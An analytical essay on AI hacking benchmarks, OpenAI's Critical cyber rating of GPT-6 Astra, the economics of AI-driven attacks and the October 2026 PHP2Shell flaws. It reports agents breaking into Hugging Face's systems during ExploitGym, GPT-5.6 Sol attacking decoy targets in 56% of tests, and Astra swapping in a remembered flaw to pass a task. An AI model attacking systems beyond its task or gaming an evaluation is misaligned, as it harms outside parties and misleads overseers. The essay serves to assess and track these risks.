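VulnLMP is an internal OpenAI test in which a model spends days looking for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. The model has to choose where to look, discard false leads and try to turn a crash into a working attack. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found credible leads, but neither built a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI took this as evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached High but not Critical. The main weakness was judging which leads were worth pursuing.

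**ExploitBench**, which Epoch AI credits to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, scored 100%.

**ExploitGym** has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs code on the target. This is still difficult. Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of the launch figures.

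GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, the model could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. This resembles the CVE-Bench run in which AutoGPT broke into the payroll application through an uncatalogued flaw, except that Astra relied on memory.

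OpenAI then built a version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze. Memorization may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because the newer flaws could be harder and OpenAI reports the result differently. The original benchmark gives full marks if any of five attempts ends in running arbitrary code, while OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of such successes. But Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws it could not have memorized is better evidence of skill than its 100% on the original benchmark.

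Harder tests can also be more dangerous to run. Agents taking ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment that placed decoy targets around the benchmark's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. One of the CVE-Bench agents had taken a similar shortcut in 2025, but it stayed inside the test network and only invalidated a score. The current version of ExploitGym keeps the test environment offline during each run.

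### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later it released the model with new safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

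CVE-Bench was not used in the rating because OpenAI had retired it, along with its internal capture-the-flag exercises, after models came too close to the maximum score. OpenAI also dropped VulnLMP in favor of public benchmarks and tests supervised by experts.

The expert tests are the most important evidence because they match the definition of Critical most closely. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Its experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the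 attack to the official release.

In a similar test on an operating system, the model found several unknown flaws and within 12 hours used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

Outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and it solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but that neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

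These findings do not necessarily conflict, since the targets and working conditions differed. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can break into some well-defended systems without help. The definition requires that it can do so in "many" of them, which is more a matter of judgment. The company describes one browser and one operating system, plus an internal test in which Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges, nearly all based on unknown flaws. The rating is reasonable given that evidence, particularly since underestimating such a model would be worse than overestimating it.

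### What governments have done

Zhu and colleagues thank the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing advanced AI, for contributing to the development of CVE-Bench, but they do not say what it contributed. The acknowledgement shows that officials took an interest in the project, but not that they used the benchmark or based any policy on it. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge research funding from two private sources, Open Philanthropy and the Schmidt Sciences Foundation.

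The institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GPT-5.5 before release. OpenAI gave it both the launch model and a version that refused fewer requests. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. On other hacking tasks, CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Its 32-step network test, The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It covers a later stage of an attack than CVE-Bench does, because the attacker is already inside a company's network and has to move from machine to machine.

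The institute concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's seven successes in ten attempts that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if given access and told to attack. It cautioned that real networks are larger and more complicated. The model never finished the attack on a second simulated network, which had antivirus software on every machine, but it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

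The choice of measure again makes a large difference in the institute's shorter exercises. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% by pass@1 and 90.5% by pass@5 on expert-level tasks. Fang's group reported its results using the same two measures, but they are common in AI research, so their use here is not evidence of the group's influence. OpenAI's descriptions of the British and American tests don't mention CVE-Bench or the 2024 papers.

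## Whether cheaper attacks favor the attacker

Each of the three 2024 papers estimates the cost of an attack and finds GPT-4 cheaper than a human expert. These estimates seem to support a common worry that AI will make attacks so cheap that defenders cannot keep up. Whether defenders can keep up depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy attacking is relative to defending, given what each side must spend.

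In the peer-reviewed version of the third paper, Zhu and colleagues say it is unclear whether agents will help offense or defense more. All three papers cite *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a 2022 report by Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, but none works out what its own cost figures imply for the balance between offense and defense. The first comes closest, predicting that automated hacking would make attacks much cheaper and therefore more common.

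Fang's group is the clearest user of its own cost figures. It reused the February paper's hourly wage in the April paper, and it compared the third paper's costs with those in the April paper. OpenAI also counts failed attempts as a cost to the attacker, but the idea is common, so this isn't evidence that the company took it from Fang's papers.

### How the papers priced an attack

The average cost of a successful attack is the average cost of one run divided by the share of runs that succeed. In April a run cost $3.52, nearly all of it for the web pages and logs that GPT-4 had to read, and 40% of runs succeeded. An attacker would need 2.5 runs per success on average, at a cost of $8.80.

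| Experiment | Cost per run | Pass@1 | Cost per success | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice websites | $4.19 | 42.7% | $9.81 | About $80 (five checks of 20 minutes) |
| Real flaws, with the description | $3.52 | 40% | $8.80 | $25 (30 minutes) |
| Real flaws, team without the description | $4.39 | 18% | $24.40 | $75 (90 minutes) |

To estimate the cost of human labor, Fang and colleagues assumed a security analyst earning $100,000 a year, or about $50 an hour. After carrying out several of the February attacks themselves, they guessed that checking a site for one vulnerability takes about 20 minutes. Five checks would cost $83, which they rounded to $80. They call the results rough approximations, and the later papers include similar warnings.

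The February comparison is lopsided because it counts the cost of five attempts for the human but only 2.3 runs for the agent, the number it needs per success. Five runs of the agent would cost $21, which cuts its advantage from eightfold to fourfold. The average cost of $4.19 per run is also based on only five runs.

The comparison also depends heavily on the assumed wage. If the working times are right, a human would cost the same as the agent at about $6 an hour in February, $18 in April and $16 in the team experiment. A criminal group in a low-wage country could plausibly hire someone for less than $16, so the agent was not clearly cheaper in the two experiments on real software.

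But the working times could instead be too low. When Zhu and colleagues in the same group later built CVE-Bench, they needed 5 to 24 hours to set up each application and exploit its flaw, which would cost $250 to $1,200 at the same wage. An attacker doesn't have to set up the application, but 30 minutes still looks optimistic for many real flaws.

The formula also counts every repeat of the same break-in as a new success. In February GPT-4 succeeded in 32 of 75 runs, but on only 11 different sites, and an attacker gains little from hacking one site five times. Dividing the full bill for five runs at every target by the number of targets exploited gives about $29 per target in February, $20 in April and $51 for the team. An attacker who stopped at the first success on each target would pay less, around $18 in February, judging by GPT-4's success rate on each site. That is still nearly twice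 the published figure, because the attacker keeps paying for attempts on sites that GPT-4 cannot break into.

For CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues report only the cost per run, from $0.60 for Cy-Agent to $1.70 for T-Agent. A low cost per run does not imply a low cost per successful attack. In the team experiment, the open model Llama 3.1 cost $0.30 a run and never succeeded. On CVE-Bench, the best result without a description of the vulnerability was about five of 40 applications exploited in 200 runs. That is $32 per exploited application at AutoGPT's cost of $0.80 a run, or $68 at T-Agent's. Runs had become cheaper since 2024, but the targets were harder, so the cost of exploiting one was about the same or higher.

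### What the estimates leave out

All these figures assume a target that the researchers know is vulnerable, but a real attacker has to find one. The February trial on real websites gives some idea of the difference, since GPT-4 found one flaw in about 50 sites. Fang and colleagues do not report how many times they ran the agent on each site. At one run per site, finding the flaw cost about $209, and at five runs, about $1,050. These estimates are only illustrative, but even the lower one is 21 times the published $9.81.

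A human would also have to search for vulnerable sites. By the paper's own guess, having a person check each of the 50 sites once, for 20 minutes, would cost about $830, still four times as much as using the agent. Leaving out the search for targets makes attacks look much cheaper than they are, but it does not necessarily exaggerate the agent's advantage over a person. An automatic scanner would be a better comparison for this job, because it can search many sites for textbook flaws at almost no cost.

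The attacker also has to know which runs worked. In April and June the researchers checked this by hand and did not include their time in the cost. If someone paid $50 an hour spends five minutes checking each run, the April paper's cost per success rises from $8.80 to about $19. A program could do some of the checking, but the faults in CVE-Bench's first grader show how hard it is to write a reliable one.

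An attacker must also turn access into money. The one real site that GPT-4 found a way into held no personal information, so there was nothing to steal. Even on a more valuable site, the break-in may be a small part of the expense. Suppose an extortion gang spends $1,000 per victim, $80 of it on getting in. An agent that gets in for $9.81 reduces the total by only 7%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis would require knowledge of how criminal organizations work, and they leave that analysis out of the paper.

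### Costs since 2024

The third paper predicted that an agent as capable as GPT-4o would become three to six times cheaper within one to two years. Progress since then has been at least roughly in line with that. Irregular found that the average cost per success on CyScenarioBench, its test of longer attack scenarios, fell 2.7-fold from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The comparison is inexact because the prediction holds ability constant, while Irregular's result also includes any improvement in the success rate.

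Higher success rates can reduce costs only so far. If the price of a run stays the same, raising the success rate from 40% to 90% cuts the cost per success by about 56%, but going from 90% to 100% cuts it by only another 10%. GPT-5.3-Codex had already reached 90% on OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, so for web flaws like those, most further savings will have to come from cheaper runs.

The cost of a successful attack can change much more on hard targets. If a model never succeeds, there is no finite cost per success, however cheap the runs are. Once a model succeeds even occasionally, the cost becomes finite. That change probably matters more for the offense-defense balance than cheaper attacks on weak websites, and the 2024 figures don't measure it.

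### From cheaper attacks to an advantage

Falling costs do not by themselves favor attackers. The argument that they do needs four premises:

1. AI makes attacks cheaper.
2. Cost was what held attackers back.
3. Defenders gain less from the same tools.
4. Patches arrive too late to make up the difference.

The evidence that attacks are getting cheaper is good, at least for the part of an attack that the experiments cover.

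It is less clear that cost was what held attackers back. The best argument that it did concerns small targets. A website worth $30 to a criminal is not worth $80 of an expert's time, but it is worth attacking for $10. Agents can also work on thousands of sites at once, which no team of experts could do. But Rohlf's point about conventional tools applies here too, since anyone could already use them to attack sites with textbook flaws for almost nothing. Cheap agents therefore matter mainly for flaws that those tools miss. Some flaws are of this kind, since ZAP and Metasploit exploited none of the June targets.

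The claim that defenders gain less is based on their old disadvantage of having to close every way in when an attacker needs only one. Closing these gaps still takes human work. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that the foundation behind the web language PHP is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. AI that finds flaws faster than volunteers can repair them could leave everyone worse off for a while.

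Defenders have advantages too. They can test their own systems before anyone attacks, without having to hide, and they have the source code even when it isn't public. One repair protects everybody who installs it. In the third paper, Zhu and colleagues suggest that professional testers could use agents to check systems more often, though they did not test this. Their team of agents started with information that a site's owner always has, such as a user account, so its position was in some ways closer to a defender's than an attacker's. At the paper's prices, running the team five times a week would have cost about $1,100 a year, which is affordable for a business but not for most volunteer projects.

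The Fang papers are most relevant to the claim that patches arrive too late. Judging by the April results of Fang and colleagues, the published description cut the cost of exploiting a flaw from about $264 to $20, if runs cost the same with or without it. The $264 figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single success. Defenders can use a description to see what to repair, but it also makes attacks on unrepaired systems much cheaper. A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Anthropic's model built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

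Attackers could move quickly without AI. Public exploits already existed for most of the April flaws. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* describes a more recent case, from July 2026, in which attack tools appeared online within hours of WordPress flaws being disclosed. Scanning began immediately, and Elastic soon saw signs of the attack on its customers' systems. Elastic does not say whether AI played any part. AI speeds up an existing race between attackers and system owners, and the result depends largely on how quickly owners install patches.

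### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP was a hard test of this argument because it runs on about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without an account run code on a server.

Accounts differ on what AI contributed. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, says AI discovered the flaws. According to Whittaker, researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a research team called Calif built working exploits with the help of AI. Whittaker's account is more detailed, and if it is right, AI did more to make these flaws easier to exploit than to make them easier to find.

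Calif reported its findings to the PHP Foundation, and over the following months the largest hosting companies received patches ahead of the public release. The flaws did not stay completely secret. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17. According to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), a post about the flaws leaked on the forum Hacker News on October 20.

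Many attempts followed, but very few succeeded at first. On October 22, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet.

By October 26, decoy servers run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws, from over 600 addresses. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organization. Another researcher's decoys had recorded 35 break-ins, but on a server set up to make the attack easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

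This is evidence against the idea that cost held attackers back. Trying was nearly free, and attempts came from hundreds of addresses. Most attackers seem to have lacked an exploit that worked reliably on servers with different settings. Building one was possible. The head of the security company Trail of Bits said the company had an exploit that worked on standard configurations, which it did not release.

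Confirmed attacks came later in the week. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reported on October 29 that the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that had breached servers affiliated with the US government. The attackers had adapted the exploit to one type of firewall and combined it with a Linux flaw to gain full control. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) calls the exploit AI-assisted.

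If that is correct, AI helped a capable attacker with skilled, custom work against chosen targets. The February paper describes a different danger, in which cheap automation makes website hacking more common. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported on October 30 that attackers had taken over firewalls but had not compromised any WordPress site.

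Whittaker credits the early distribution of repairs with preventing many break-ins, and adds that it was lucky the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations are plausible, and one case is not enough to tell which mattered more. The difference matters because defenders can organize early distribution again, but the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

Patching was also far from complete. Arghire put the number of exposed systems that might be affected at over 22.6 million, and many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. How fast owners could respond depended heavily on preparation. Deniz, a developer, secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours, thanks to an existing inventory of each server's PHP version and automatic upgrade tools. Then, on November 23, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same route.

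The scare cost defenders money even where no attack succeeded. Japanese banks went offline, and Deniz reports that the official advice was to take websites down until the fix was ready. Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. With hindsight, many of the shutdowns were probably unnecessary, but on October 21 it was reasonable to fear that a reliable exploit would appear within hours. A cost-per-success figure leaves out what defenders spend on such precautions.
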